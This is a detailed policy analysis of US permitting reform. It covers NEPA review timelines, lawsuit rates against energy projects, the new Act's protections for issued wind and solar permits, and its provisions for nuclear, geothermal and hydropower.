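The 4.5-year figure is an average for 2010 to 2018, and a few extremely slow reviews pull it up. Federal agencies finished 1,903 impact statements between 2010 and 2024, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). Of these, 542 took two years or less, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years. The median time from the notice that opens a review to the agency's final decision gives a better idea of the usual wait. It was 3.5 years in 2010–2018 and 2.5 years in 2021–2024. The average also fell, to 3.8 years in the later period.

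In its newer figures, the Council counts time only until the agency publishes the final statement, usually about three months before the decision. The 2023 deadlines use the same end point.

| Year of final statement | Median time | Finished within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
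| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

Most of the improvement came before Congress set the two-year deadline in June 2023, and it is too early to credit the deadline with the rest. Any review that began after the law passed and finished by the end of 2024 took at most 19 months, so it could not have missed the deadline. A fair test would follow every review that began in a given year, including those still unfinished.

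The evidence on the same law's page limits is somewhat better. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), an analysis for the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, found that the median energy impact statement shrank from 260 pages to 212 after the law passed. But 35% of the newer statements exceeded 300 pages, the limit for even the most complex projects.

Solar farms complete environmental review faster than most projects. Zapatka and Landau found that the median impact statement took 21 months for solar and 33 months for low-carbon energy as a whole, which includes nuclear power and transmission. Onshore wind takes longer than solar. *How Long Does It Take?*, a 2025 report from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, found that statements completed between 2009 and 2023 took an average of 27 months for 32 solar projects and 45 months for 16 onshore wind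 projects.

The shorter environmental assessment isn't always quick, either. The median for solar was 12 months, exactly the limit that Congress set in 2023.

Permitting reform may now save some energy projects much less review time than before. In 2025 the Interior Department adopted emergency procedures that aim to finish an environmental impact statement in about 28 days and an environmental assessment in 14. The procedures cover many kinds of energy projects, including geothermal plants, but exclude wind and solar.

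### What the official clock misses

Official review times leave out work that agencies and developers do before the formal notice. Resources for the Future found that 12 of 21 solar projects with a known application date waited more than two years for their review to begin. Environmental studies probably took up part of that time. A critic quoted in E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump’s fossil energy permitting sprint* called the practice a "starting block loophole" and said the second Trump administration had ended it. If so, official review times could rise even if developers wait no longer than before.

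The clock also keeps running when nobody is working on the review. The Council doesn't subtract pauses, whether the agency or the developer caused them. Resources for the Future looked into 11 slow solar reviews and found three main explanations:

- In four cases the developer changed the design or the project changed owners, sometimes through bankruptcy, as cheap photovoltaic panels displaced an older technology that used the sun's heat.
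- In four others, environmental or tribal concerns led to a smaller or different project.
- In the remaining three, the agency's own process was slow.

Only the last group clearly fits the kind of delay that the Act's supporters describe. The redesigned projects could count as delay or as a benefit of the review, depending on what one thinks the review is for.

Projects often wait a long time after approval, too. Of the 24 solar projects that developers neither abandoned nor substantially modified, nine were still not operating four years after approval. None of the 16 with complete records was fully operating within five years of its first federal step. If a solar farm takes seven years from application to operation, a 27-month review is about a third of that time.

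### How often opponents sue

Nearly all decisions under NEPA are categorical exclusions. The rate of one lawsuit for every 450 decisions, which the law's defenders sometimes cite, is therefore a poor guide to how often power plants and pipelines are challenged in court.

*NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) covers 355 large energy and transport projects that completed an impact statement between 2010 and mid-2018. Bennon and Wilson searched legal databases for lawsuits against each project and checked in 2022 whether it had been built. Opponents had sued over 28% of the projects, and 89% of the challenged projects faced a NEPA claim.

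| Type of project | Number studied | Average review | Challenged in court | Still in planning or construction in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 22 | 2.4 years | 64% | 9% |
| Pipelines | 18 | 2.1 years | 56% | 6% |
| Wind | 13 | 3.6 years | 38% | 15% |
| Transmission | 42 | 3.8 years | 31% | 31% |
| New highways | 31 | 9.6 years | 26% | 65% |

These groups are small. Bennon and Wilson report 50% for pipelines in their text but 56% in their table, a difference of one project. They didn't separate gas pipelines from oil pipelines.

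The solar rate may be a poor guide to the future. In *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, Fraas, Joiner and colleagues (2025) followed a longer list of projects through 2023 and found challenges to 12 of 32 solar projects with an impact statement (38%) and to eight of 16 wind projects. They found challenges to only three of the 41 wind, solar and geothermal projects that needed just an environmental assessment.

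Many of the solar lawsuits came from an unusual rush in 2010 and 2011, when the Bureau of Land Management hurried through reviews so that developers could start building in time to qualify for stimulus money. Opponents sued over ten of these "fast-track" solar projects and three wind projects, complaining of inadequate studies and too little consultation with tribes. Fraas and colleagues list no new lawsuits against the Bureau's wind and solar reviews after 2014. They suggest that opponents gave up because they kept losing, or that developers learned to choose less sensitive sites and negotiate earlier. The Bureau also finished very few large wind and solar reviews in those years, so opponents had fewer to challenge.

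Rushing the reviews seems to have led to lawsuits in this episode, and other efforts to speed up reviews could do the same. That risk matters less under the Act, because a NEPA lawsuit can no longer stop construction.

### How much time the lawsuits take

Agencies usually win lawsuits over their NEPA reviews. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors limits on these lawsuits, studied 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022 in *Understanding NEPA Litigation*. Agencies won about 80% of them, but only 71% of those about energy. The institute's larger 2025 study, *The Procedural Hangover*, added district courts and covered more than 1,400 cases. Judges found a legal flaw and ordered more work in 26% of rulings. The median project spent 19 months in court, and for energy projects the median time from final approval to final ruling was three years.

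A developer can keep building during a lawsuit unless a judge orders a halt or the lenders refuse to go ahead. Four of the 12 challenged solar projects that Fraas and colleagues studied were producing power before the appeals court ruled. The Breakthrough Institute treats the time a lawsuit takes as delay, so the claim in its first study that lawsuits delayed energy projects by 3.9 years on average is too strong.

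Their comparison of finished projects also suggests a small average effect. Challenged wind and solar projects took an average of 41.2 months to go from approval to operation, compared with 40.9 months for unchallenged ones. Challenged solar farms took about 15 months less than unchallenged ones, while challenged wind farms seem to have taken longer. The comparison leaves out projects that never opened.

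Of the 92 wind, solar and geothermal projects in the study, lawsuits helped kill at least three and seriously delayed six more, or about a tenth in total. Some of these cases had little to do with NEPA. A dispute over a state air permit held up a California geothermal plant for about seven years, and neighbors in Iowa fought a solar farm over local zoning. The Act's limits on NEPA lawsuits would not have helped either developer.

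Environmental law scholar Eric Biber criticized the Breakthrough Institute's larger study in *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (Legal Planet, 2025). The study's database misses cases that ended without a published ruling, which were probably shorter. It contains only projects that somebody sued over, so it can't show how common lawsuits are. And a low success rate for plaintiffs doesn't prove that most lawsuits are frivolous, because people decide whether to sue, settle or appeal for many reasons.

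Court rulings can be a poor measure of a lawsuit's effect. In the case over the Panoche Valley solar farm in California, the government won in district court, but the developer still agreed to shrink the project because environmental groups could have appealed. A count of rulings would include this case as an agency victory, even though the groups got much of what they wanted.

### How many power plants need an impact statement

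These studies all cover projects that needed a federal review, but most new power plants don't need one. About 95% of installed solar capacity is on private land, according to Zapatka and Landau. They cite earlier research showing that fewer than 5% of the wind and solar projects built between 2010 and 2021 needed an impact statement.

Those projects tend to be large, so their share of capacity is somewhat higher. Resources for the Future found that solar projects with either an impact statement or an assessment supplied about 9,000 megawatts, or 10% of the growth in solar capacity from 2010 through 2023. The figures for wind were 4,000 megawatts and 3.7%. Together, these projects supplied roughly 7% of new wind and solar capacity. The share with a full impact statement must be lower, but the count leaves out offshore wind, as well as solar farms on private land where the only federal review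 was for a connecting power line.

New gas plants seldom need an environmental impact statement. Only two appear among the 171 energy projects in Bennon and Wilson's sample, which covers more than eight years. Probably fewer than one in twenty new power plants of all types needs one, and those that do provide an estimated 5% to 10% of new capacity. Reactors and offshore wind farms are exceptions, because they always need federal approval.

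Zapatka and Landau found that agencies used categorical exclusions for 91% of roughly 32,000 energy reviews. This commonly cited figure understates the importance of federal review because many of those reviews were for research grants and administrative tasks, which nobody would expect to need a long study.

The number of impact statements also depends partly on agencies' choices. Katherine Scarlett, who leads the Council on Environmental Quality, complained in Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Environmental Adviser Sees Permitting Plans Taking Shape* that agencies too often start an impact statement "without really taking a hard look at the project." Some projects could therefore get a shorter review even without a change in the law.

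### What developers blame

Wind and solar developers put other problems ahead of reviews and lawsuits. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Survey of Utility-Scale Wind and Solar Developers Report* covered 123 people at 62 companies in 2023. In the five years before the survey, about a third of their projects had been canceled and half had run at least six months late, according to Energize Weekly's *Renewable energy projects are facing increased delays, cancellations, and big losses* (2024). The developers named local zoning, trouble connecting to the grid and opposition from residents as the main causes. Latitude Media's *Local opposition is now a leading cause of canceled clean energy projects* described local opposition and restrictive ordinances as on a par with grid connection problems.

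Local restrictions may become a larger obstacle, and the federal government can't easily remove them. The World Resources Institute's *Clean Energy's Growing Problem* cites a study of six Great Lakes states that found local laws could reduce large-scale solar development there by 18% by 2040.

Only 19% of the people invited to take the survey did so, and the researchers looked for people who worked on permitting and community relations, who may notice local opposition more than finance staff would. But the companies involved had developed about half of the country's large wind and solar projects from 2016 to 2023, according to Inside Climate News' *Community Opposition and Grid Challenges Slow the Pace of Renewable Efforts*. The respondents' answers also make sense because few of those projects needed a long federal review.

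The survey predates the Trump administration's restrictions on wind and solar, so developers might rank federal approval higher today. That wouldn't necessarily mean environmental studies had become slower, because an official who doesn't want to approve a solar farm can delay the decision after the study is finished.

Federal review ranks much higher as a cause of delay for the largest projects. In its *Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee*, the renewable energy trade group ACORE cites a Brookings Institution study of 13 clean energy and transmission projects of national priority. Impact statements and federal rights-of-way were two of the largest sources of delay, and one statement took nine years. People who disagree about NEPA's role can both be right if one is thinking mainly of these projects and the other of an ordinary solar farm in Ohio.

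Local opponents also bring federal lawsuits. On private land, residents can ask a county to refuse a zoning permit. On federal land the county has less control, so residents may sue under NEPA instead. Regional and local groups and tribes brought most of the cases that Fraas and colleagues found. If the Act makes those lawsuits less useful, some opponents will probably put more effort into state permits and local politics.

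### Costs that don't appear in the data

Some developers never propose a project because they expect the review to take too long. The Institute for Progress' *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy* calls these projects an "invisible graveyard." A solar company might pay more for farmland, or accept a less sunny site, to avoid federal land. That would help explain why so few solar farms need an impact statement, so the low share doesn't prove that NEPA is harmless. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the loss, because projects that were never proposed leave no record and a company might have avoided the federal land anyway if it was far from a power line.

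Fear of lawsuits can also lengthen a review even if nobody sues. Bennon and Wilson think this helps explain why highway reviews take so much longer than energy reviews but lead to fewer lawsuits. A state highway department can keep revising its study to answer critics. A private energy developer has its own money at stake, so it may prefer to finish the study and risk a lawsuit. Highways and energy projects differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

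If Bennon and Wilson are right, the Act could indirectly shorten some reviews by giving agencies less reason to fear lawsuits. Court records would not show this effect, which would depend on whether cautious officials change their habits.

Biber proposes a better way to measure delay from reviews and lawsuits, by listing every proposal for one important type of project and following each through review, court and construction. Resources for the Future has come closest to this, for wind and solar on federal land, but its list leaves out projects that never completed a review. Even a complete list would miss projects that nobody proposed.

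### Where the premise holds

Supporters' claim that federal review holds back energy projects is strongest for long transmission lines. Reviews of these lines took nearly four years on average. Almost a third of the lines faced lawsuits, and another third were still unfinished at least four years after their impact statements. An industry group, the American Clean Power Association, put the average review at 6.5 years in *U.S. Permitting Delays Hold Back Economy, Cost Jobs* (2023). A long line in the West can hardly avoid federal land, so its developer can't escape federal review by choosing another site, as a solar company often can.

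Pipelines often face lawsuits, but the evidence that their reviews take too long is weaker. Opponents challenged at least half of the projects in court, while the average review took only about two years. Nearly all the projects had been built or canceled by 2022. Pipeline companies therefore have more to gain from the limits on courts than from new review deadlines.

The case for permitting reform is good for wind farms on federal land, where reviews are slow and lawsuits are frequent. It is weaker for solar farms there, because most of their reviews finish within two years and the wave of lawsuits ended a decade ago. There is too little evidence on reactors to conclude much. Bennon and Wilson's sample has only two nuclear projects, which averaged more than six years in review and faced no lawsuits.

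Reviews and lawsuits are mostly not what delays solar farms, batteries and gas plants on private land, which make up the great majority of new plants. This weakens the clean-energy case for the Act, because few of the wind, solar and storage projects in the interconnection queue are waiting for an environmental impact statement. The Act's changes to NEPA would help most of them only indirectly, by allowing a transmission line they need to be built.

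## Protection of issued permits and equal treatment of wind and solar

Finishing a review doesn't guarantee that a project will go ahead. An administration that opposes a wind farm can revoke its permit, order construction to stop, or leave its application unanswered. The Trump administration took all three steps against wind projects in 2025 and 2026, and it held up solar projects too. Title IV of the Act, on project certainty, is a response to these actions. Section 1401 protects permits that agencies have already issued, section 1402 lets developers sue over unequal treatment of one type of project, and section 1403 sets a one-year deadline for some decisions.

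Congress wrote the older permitting laws assuming that agencies would try to finish their reviews on time, as the Institute for Progress' *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* explains. A court can step in if an agency approves a project without a proper review. But when an agency doesn't want to approve anything, the developer has to rely on general administrative law and a judge willing to act quickly.

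### How the administration held up wind and solar

On January 20, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to stop approving wind projects while they reviewed federal wind policy. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the freeze that December. The ruling applies to the Interior Department, the Army Corps, the EPA and the National Marine Fisheries Service, and the judge meant it to reach beyond the states that sued, according to *What the Court Decision Invalidating the Federal Wind Energy Moratorium Means*, an analysis by the law firm Nossaman. The agencies had to resume deciding on wind projects, but they could still reject them. The judge took no view on whether agencies should approve particular projects, Nossaman notes.

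The Interior Department's July 2025 memo, which sent decisions up to the Secretary, covered wind as well as solar. It also applied to some projects on private land, because they may need a wildlife permit from Interior or consultation with it. The department separately restricted wind and solar developers' access to an online tool that shows which protected species may live at a site.

Clean-energy groups sued in December 2025 over five such policies. A federal court blocked all five while the case continues and rejected the government's argument that they were only internal guidance, according to Holland & Hart's *Federal Court Halts Wind and Solar Permitting Freeze*. But the order protects only members of the nine groups that sued. The environmental consultancy ECT warned other developers in its *Regulatory Brief* that Interior could still apply the July memo to them.

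Even a wind farm on private land in Iowa needs federal clearance, because modern turbines are tall enough to require a finding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that they won't endanger aircraft. The FAA waits for the Defense Department's view before issuing that finding. Lenders, insurers and local regulators typically insist on it, so developers can't realistically build without it, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) in a lawsuit over the clearances.

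The Defense Department stopped signing the agreements that many wind farms needed for clearance, and a federal court halted the freeze after about a year. Holland & Hart's *Winds of Change* reports that the department had missed a 75-day deadline in federal law and two deadlines in its own regulations. Developers had to sue to enforce deadlines that already existed.

The administration also stopped offshore projects that already had permits. In August 2025 Interior halted Revolution Wind, which supplies Rhode Island and Connecticut, when it was about 80% complete. A judge let work resume a month later. Interior halted it again that December, along with four other wind farms, and a judge again let work continue. By October 2026 the $5 billion project was producing power, and the administration was trying again to revoke its permit (Farber 2026, *Blowing in the Wind*).

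Developers won most of these cases, but only after weeks or months of delay, and winning didn't stop the administration from trying again on other grounds. Some projects were not as successful. For example, Interior canceled its approval of Lava Ridge, a large wind farm planned on federal land in Idaho, before construction began.

### When an agency can still take back a permit

Section 1401 applies to energy and other projects that have a nonfederal sponsor and hold every federal permit they need. It covers permits in effect on or after November 6, 2026, so it can't revive the Lava Ridge wind project.

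For a qualifying project, an agency may not take new action to revoke, suspend, reopen or materially change a permit. It also may not "interfere with or prevent the construction or operation at normal capacity" of the project. The second rule matters for stop-work orders, because an agency might argue that such an order leaves the permit unchanged.

The sponsors also added "remand" to the actions the Act forbids. In 2025 Interior asked a court to send back its approval of SouthCoast Wind, an unbuilt wind farm off Massachusetts, so that the department could reconsider it, and the judge agreed. Under the Act, an agency could do this to a qualifying project only if one of the exceptions applied.

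The September bill already had exceptions for fraud, violations of law, court orders and urgent new threats, according to Jaramillo (2026), in *When “No Permit Needed” Becomes Permanent*. The substitute amendment revised and added to them. An agency may act against a permit in these main cases:

- A court has ordered it to act, or a court decision requires a response.
- There is fraud or a violation of law.
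- The action prevents harm that is "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate," including harm to human health or the environment.
- The agency acts under "any applicable law or regulation."

An agency that relies on the exception for urgent harm must tailor its response narrowly. In July 2024, a turbine blade broke at Vineyard Wind and debris washed up on Nantucket. After a similar accident, for example, Interior could still stop work on turbines that might have the same defect, but it would have more trouble justifying a halt to work on the undersea cable.

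The agency has to prove that an exception applies. Normally, the person challenging an agency has to show that it made a mistake. The September bill required "clear and convincing evidence," but the sponsors removed that phrase. The agency presumably now has to show only that an exception more likely than not applies, which is the normal standard in civil lawsuits.

A developer can ask the court to lift the agency's order and seek money. Jaramillo read the September bill as requiring an agency that failed to justify its action to pay 25 to 50 percent of the developer's costs. Those percentages don't appear in the ENR and EPW Democrats' list of changes, which does include a requirement that developers prove bad faith to collect "additional damages." If that term covers the percentage payment, a developer would get none of it when an agency stopped the project through an honest legal mistake.

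Under the substitute, the new remedies don't affect a developer's ability to prove irreparable harm. A judge normally blocks an order early in a case only if waiting would cause such harm, and harm that money can repair usually doesn't count. Without this provision, the government could have argued that the right to compensation made an injunction unnecessary.

Breakthrough Journal's *Permitting Certainty Is a Bigger Problem Than Wind Farms* notes that in 1978 Congress provided compensation for offshore oil and gas companies if the government canceled their leases. It argues for extending this protection to all federal approvals, since administrations of both parties have suspended, delayed or revoked them.

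### What pending applications get

Developers still waiting for a permit have weaker protection. In a claim of unequal treatment under section 1402, they can cite a drop in approvals compared with the previous ten years or a pattern of bad-faith denials, and the government can respond with a lawful explanation. To win, a developer has to show that the denial or delay was in bad faith and that it could build the project.

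The longer comparison period makes it harder for an administration to shift the baseline through its own refusals. For a claim filed in January 2029, a five-year period would include one year under Biden and four under Trump, while a ten-year period would include four under Biden and six under Trump. Earthjustice welcomed the change but noted that eight years of similar policy, under Trump and then a like-minded successor, would still shift the baseline.

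If an agency misses the one-year deadline in section 1403, the developer can go to court, but the project isn't automatically approved. The table shows how protection depends on a project's stage.

| Stage of the project | Main protection |
|---|---|
| Needs an assessment or impact statement | The one-year and two-year NEPA deadlines; a claim of unequal treatment under section 1402 |
| Needs neither | The one-year deadline in section 1403; a claim under section 1402 |
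| Has some of its federal permits but not all | The same protection for the remaining applications; section 1401 doesn't yet protect the permits it has |
| Has every federal permit it needs | Section 1401 |

The one-year deadline could help with Defense Department and FAA clearances if courts treat them as decisions about "construction or operation." Where another law gives the agency only 75 days, that shorter deadline still applies.

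Before the sponsors revised the bill, lawyers worried that a company might engineer a delay to win a large payment, according to Heatmap News' *Why Project Certainty Is the Thorniest Part of the Permitting Bill* (2026). The bad-faith requirement makes that harder, as does the rule that payments under section 1402 need a court ruling or a court-approved settlement. Earthjustice saw a related risk that the administration and a friendly developer could use a lawsuit to arrange a payout from the Judgment Fund, the Treasury account that pays claims against the government.

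### A wind farm that is 80 percent built

Suppose a company has spent $4 billion on a $5 billion offshore wind farm and holds every federal permit. The Interior Department then orders it to stop work, citing a threat to military radar. Each day of delay costs the company $2 million.

Before the Act, the company would have sued for an injunction, which required showing that it was likely to win and that the delay was causing irreparable harm. If the judge took a month, as in the first Revolution Wind case, the company would have lost about $60 million. Interior could then have issued another order with a different explanation, and a second month would have cost another $60 million. The company might have sued separately for breach of its lease, but such cases can take years.

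Under the Act, the company still has to sue, and crews still have to stop work until a judge or Interior lifts the order. But now Interior has to prove that an exception applies. If it shows an immediate threat to a radar station, it can probably stop the turbines that interfere with the radar, but perhaps not the whole project.

If Interior can't justify the order, the court can lift it. If the company also proves bad faith, it could collect $1 billion to $2 billion, assuming the September percentages apply to everything it has spent. Under the substitute, any settlement money must go toward finishing the wind farm, so the government can't use a settlement to pay the company to abandon the project.

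A second stop-work order might be harder to issue, because agencies now need a court order before they act again against projects that had already won an injunction. That rule should protect the five wind farms halted in December 2025, but it is less clear whether it covers a project that wins its first injunction after the Act.

Section 1401 does not cover the wind farm if it still needs one federal approval, perhaps because the company has moved a cable. The company could still bring the older kind of lawsuit, but without the new compensation or burden of proof.

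### Can an unwilling agency still say no?

Critics who think the protection is too weak can point to that gap. An administration can stop a solar farm without revoking any permits by withholding the last one the project needs, or by rejecting the application and citing a plausible reason, such as damage to tortoise habitat. Courts can require the agency to make a lawful decision, but they usually can't require it to grant the permit.

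Legal Planet's *The FREEDOM Act and Permit Certainty* (2026), about an earlier House bill, noted that revoking a permit is fairly easy to define, but "fair consideration" and unreasonable delay are much harder. Section 1402 addresses this partly with statistics, but a drop in approvals takes time to become clear, and a small developer may run out of money before then.

Bad faith may be easier to prove against this administration than against most. In August 2025 Trump wrote on social media that his administration would not approve wind or solar projects, and a developer's lawyer would cite that post as evidence. But officials who learn from the earlier cases can write individual denials that mention only wildlife or aviation safety.

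Supporters put more weight on deterrence. Jaramillo quotes Jane Flegal of the Searchlight Institute as saying the provisions were "meant to deter what Trump is doing to wind right now." Deterrence should work best for projects under construction, where the developer has spent the most and the government would risk the largest payment. It will work less well if the money comes from the Treasury rather than the agency's own budget, because an official who strongly opposes wind power might accept that cost to taxpayers.

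The Democratic sponsors' answer combines three sections. Section 1401 protects permits already issued, and sections 1402 and 1403 give developers new ways to challenge refusals and failures to respond. Together they improve on existing law, especially for offshore wind farms. But for solar projects still waiting for approval, the Act mainly gives developers better grounds to sue.

### Do protected projects escape later environmental laws?

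Other critics think section 1401 protects too much. The September bill would have exempted fully permitted projects from future regulations, an exemption Heatmap News called clearly accidental. In October more than 140 environmental groups warned that even routine enforcement might count as "interfering" with a project, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *140+ Groups Urge Congress to Reject ‘Project Certainty’ in Permitting Bill* (2026).

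The sponsors responded by adding the exception for actions under "any applicable law or regulation" and a clause saying that section 1401 doesn't limit any authority under applicable law. After these changes, Bookbinder still expected permitted projects to escape later federal laws.

Arnold & Porter disagreed in its memo for C2ES Action, arguing that the new exception lets agencies adopt general rules and apply them to projects that already have permits. Inspections usually don't change a permit, and fines usually don't prevent a plant from operating. Even an order to install pollution controls may be allowed, because a plant's normal operation must comply with the law.

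Earthjustice considered the exception too vague to settle the question. If it covers every action an agency can connect to some law, it removes most of the protection section 1401 is supposed to provide. Courts might therefore read it narrowly, which would bring back the original problem.

This uncertainty affects both criticisms. A broad reading would let a future EPA limit pollution from existing coal plants, but it might also let Interior stop a wind farm under its general authority over offshore leases. A narrow reading would protect the wind farm but make the coal plants harder to regulate. Arnold & Porter's emphasis on generally applicable rules suggests a sensible middle position, in which an agency could tighten standards for all coal plants but would need a stronger reason to single out one permitted project. The wording doesn't guarantee that judges will adopt this position.

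The sponsors have a harder time justifying protection for permits that an agency issued illegally. The exception for court decisions applies only if someone else sues, since the federal government can't sue itself. If the permit is illegal because of a poor NEPA review, it stays in force even if the lawsuit succeeds. A new administration would have to rely on the vague exception for action under other laws, or show urgent harm.

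Sankar (2026), in *Yes, the Permitting Bill Really Could Lock in Illegal Permits*, agreed with John Podesta, a former climate adviser to Biden, that the Trump administration would rush out permits. Arnold & Porter read the Act as protecting only final decisions, so it thought the Act was unlikely to shield undisclosed or unfinished ones from challenge. Under that reading, some rushed decisions would be unprotected, but a formal permit issued in the administration's last month would still be protected.

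Jaramillo gives the example of the portable gas turbines that power some data centers. The EPA has considered treating them like construction equipment, which doesn't need a permit for each site. The September bill also protected an agency's finding that a project needs no further permit. If the EPA sent individual data centers letters with such findings, a later administration could change the general rule but might struggle to withdraw the letters. These letters would then get the same protection as a permit that went through modeling and public comment.

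The sponsors accepted protection for fossil fuel projects as part of the bargain. At a January hearing, Capito said any bill had to be "project neutral" and provide finality, according to KDCR Partners' *EPW Committee Hearing Summary* (2026). Project neutrality is a good argument against making permits permanent only for wind farms, but it doesn't address the objection that a permit can be unlawful whatever kind of project it allows.

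There is also no good estimate of which side gains more. The sponsors relied on modeling by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, to show that the bill would reduce emissions, but Bookbinder notes that the modeling left out Title IV. The answer depends on how many wind, solar, gas and mining projects get all their permits before January 2029, and on how the next president would otherwise have treated them.

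### The first days after the signing

In early December 2026, the Act had been law for only a few days, so it was too early to tell whether agencies would treat wind and solar differently. According to SEJ's *Trump Signs Permitting Bill That Could Curb His Attacks on Wind* (2026), the big open question was whether Trump would still try to block renewable energy.

Revolution Wind may provide an early test, because the administration was still trying to pull its permit in October and will have to persuade a court first if it continues. For solar developers, a better test would be whether Interior drops the July 2025 memo for everyone, including companies outside the nine groups that sued.

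## Rules for particular kinds of power plant

Most of the Act applies to any project that needs federal approval, but it also contains rules for particular energy sources. Many closely resemble smaller bills the House was already considering. Some, such as those making repairs easier at existing dams, could produce results within a year or two. Others concern reactors and offshore wind farms that would take ten years or more to plan and build.

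### Nuclear

Until the Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to hold a hearing before letting a company build a commercial reactor, even if nobody objected. In these uncontested hearings, the commissioners examine a review that their staff have already finished. People who object to a reactor can ask for a separate hearing.

Section 1501 updates the hearing procedures. It appears to follow a House bill that, according to NAM, the manufacturers' association, would make public hearings optional for some decisions. A House subcommittee approved that bill and five other nuclear bills by voice vote in July, according to Daily Energy Insider's *House subcommittee advances six nuclear bills to streamline NRC licensing* (2026). Democrats backed most of them but warned that their support depended on protecting the NRC's independence. At an uncontested hearing, NRC staff must explain their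 conclusions in public, which matters more when people suspect political pressure on the agency.

Skipping the hearing would probably save a few months at the end of a review, but construction takes much longer. The two newest US reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licenses in February 2012 and began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024.

Section 1502 covers uranium enrichment plants, which make fuel for reactors. Under the old law, every enrichment plant needed a full environmental impact statement and a formal hearing. Hill Heat (2026) reported that the House's American Enrichment Deployment Act would remove both requirements and license enrichment plants like other nuclear fuel facilities. People affected by a plant could still request a hearing. If section 1502 works the same way, the NRC could use a shorter review for a simple expansion.

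The United States imports roughly 80% of its enriched uranium, according to Legis1. About 20% still comes from Russia, but a ban on Russian supplies takes full effect in 2028. New enrichment plants could therefore help existing reactors as well as new ones. But the large enrichment plant in New Mexico took two and a half years to license and another four to begin production. A company that applies in 2027 would have trouble producing much fuel before the early 2030s, even with a shorter review.

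Section 1503 covers how deadlines apply to certain nuclear facilities. The NRC already had demanding deadlines. A 2024 law gave it 25 months to decide on some new reactors at existing nuclear sites, and a 2025 executive order required it to decide on any new reactor within 18 months. Harrell (2026) told a House subcommittee that the agency was working on dozens of rule changes affecting nearly every part of licensing. The nuclear title's main contribution may be to make some of these changes harder for a later president to reverse.

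The substitute also added section 2261, which requires public announcements about the Energy Department's actions on certain nuclear facilities. The department can authorize some test reactors without an NRC license. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear License Reforms Draw Bipartisan Support from House Panel* (2026) described a similar House proposal to make the department announce its licensing decisions. Such announcements would give the public more information about these reactors without getting them running sooner.

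Reopening closed plants would provide most of the nuclear power that could be added by 2031. Companies planned to restart reactors in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Iowa with a combined capacity of about 2,200 megawatts. These plants don't need a new construction permit, so the rule on uncontested hearings was not an obstacle to reopening them.

### Geothermal

A geothermal plant uses hot water or steam from underground to generate electricity. Many of the best sites are on federal land in the West, where a developer needs a lease under the Geothermal Steam Act of 1970 and then permits to explore, drill and build. NEPA can apply at each stage, so one plant may go through several reviews.

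In 2005 Congress made permitting easier for oil and gas companies by giving them categorical exclusions for some drilling on federal land, such as a new well at a site where a company had drilled within the previous five years. A House bill, the STEAM Act, would extend these exclusions to geothermal, according to a memo from the state energy officials' association, NASEO (2026). Section 2229 of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act covers the same subject. The House passed a geothermal package by voice vote in June, as Roll Call's *Congress finds a unifying issue — geothermal energy* (2026) reported.

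To speed up drilling permits, the September bill also required the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) to complete them within 60 days and exempted low-disturbance exploration from further environmental review, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' fact sheet *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper Energy*. Under a related House bill, the 60 days begin only after the agency has completed its required reviews, Canary Media's *House passes bipartisan measures to speed geothermal energy projects* explains. A deadline like that prevents officials from delaying a decision once the reviews are done, but it can't shorten the reviews.

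BLM approved the Dixie Meadows project in Nevada, planned at up to 60 megawatts, in November 2021. The Fish and Wildlife Service then listed the Dixie Valley toad as endangered, and BLM delayed construction. During the consultation that followed, the developer cut the project to a single plant of about 12 megawatts. A memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) blames the delay on the agency's fear of lawsuits. But the Endangered Species Act required the consultation, so a 60-day limit on drilling permits might not have saved the larger project.

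Section 2226 covers applications that an agency is processing during a lawsuit over a lease. Its heading closely matches the main provision of the House's *Geothermal Energy Advancement Act*. Other sections cover royalties, a geothermal ombudsman and a guide to best practices for permits.

Section 2225 is more controversial. It removes the federal permit requirement on certain land. The House had approved this change 231–186 as a separate bill, with only 22 Democrats in favor, according to E&E News' *House approves geothermal permitting legislation*. Ripon Advance's *Hoeven leads legislation to unleash geothermal energy development, production* (2026) reported that the Senate version of that bill applied where the federal government owned none of the surface and less than half of the underground geothermal resource. States would still issue permits there. Supporters consider the federal permit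 redundant, but removing it may also remove the federal decision that triggers NEPA.

Some of these changes overlap with steps the administration had already taken. On April 28, 2026, BLM created its own categorical exclusion for small exploration projects, according to the law firm Beatty Wozniak (2026). BLM says the exclusion covers projects that disturb up to 10 acres. A later administration could withdraw the exclusion much more easily than change the Act.

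Geothermal plants supply only about 4 gigawatts of US capacity, but newer drilling methods could open many more sites. Fervo Energy began drilling at its Cape Station project in Utah in 2023 and planned to deliver the first 100 megawatts in 2026. If other companies can match that three-year schedule, a project that gets its permits a year earlier because of the Act could be running by 2031. That might add several hundred megawatts. But drilling is still expensive, and many test wells fail. According to Canary Media's *New permitting reform law could boost geothermal power plants*, the Act should make exploration easier, but big barriers remain.

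### Hydropower

FERC licenses nonfederal dams for 30 to 50 years at a time. An owner who wants a new license has to begin the process at least five years before the old one expires. Other federal agencies can impose conditions, such as a fish ladder or a minimum water flow, and FERC has to include them even if it thinks they cost too much.

Section 2232 deals with these conditions, and the Institute for Progress describes the September version as limiting them. Lighter conditions could save an owner millions of dollars and leave more water for the turbines, but less for fish. The effect on power supply would appear slowly, because it depends on when each license comes up for renewal. A dam whose license expires during the renewal process normally keeps running on one-year licenses, so a faster decision doesn't add power by itself.

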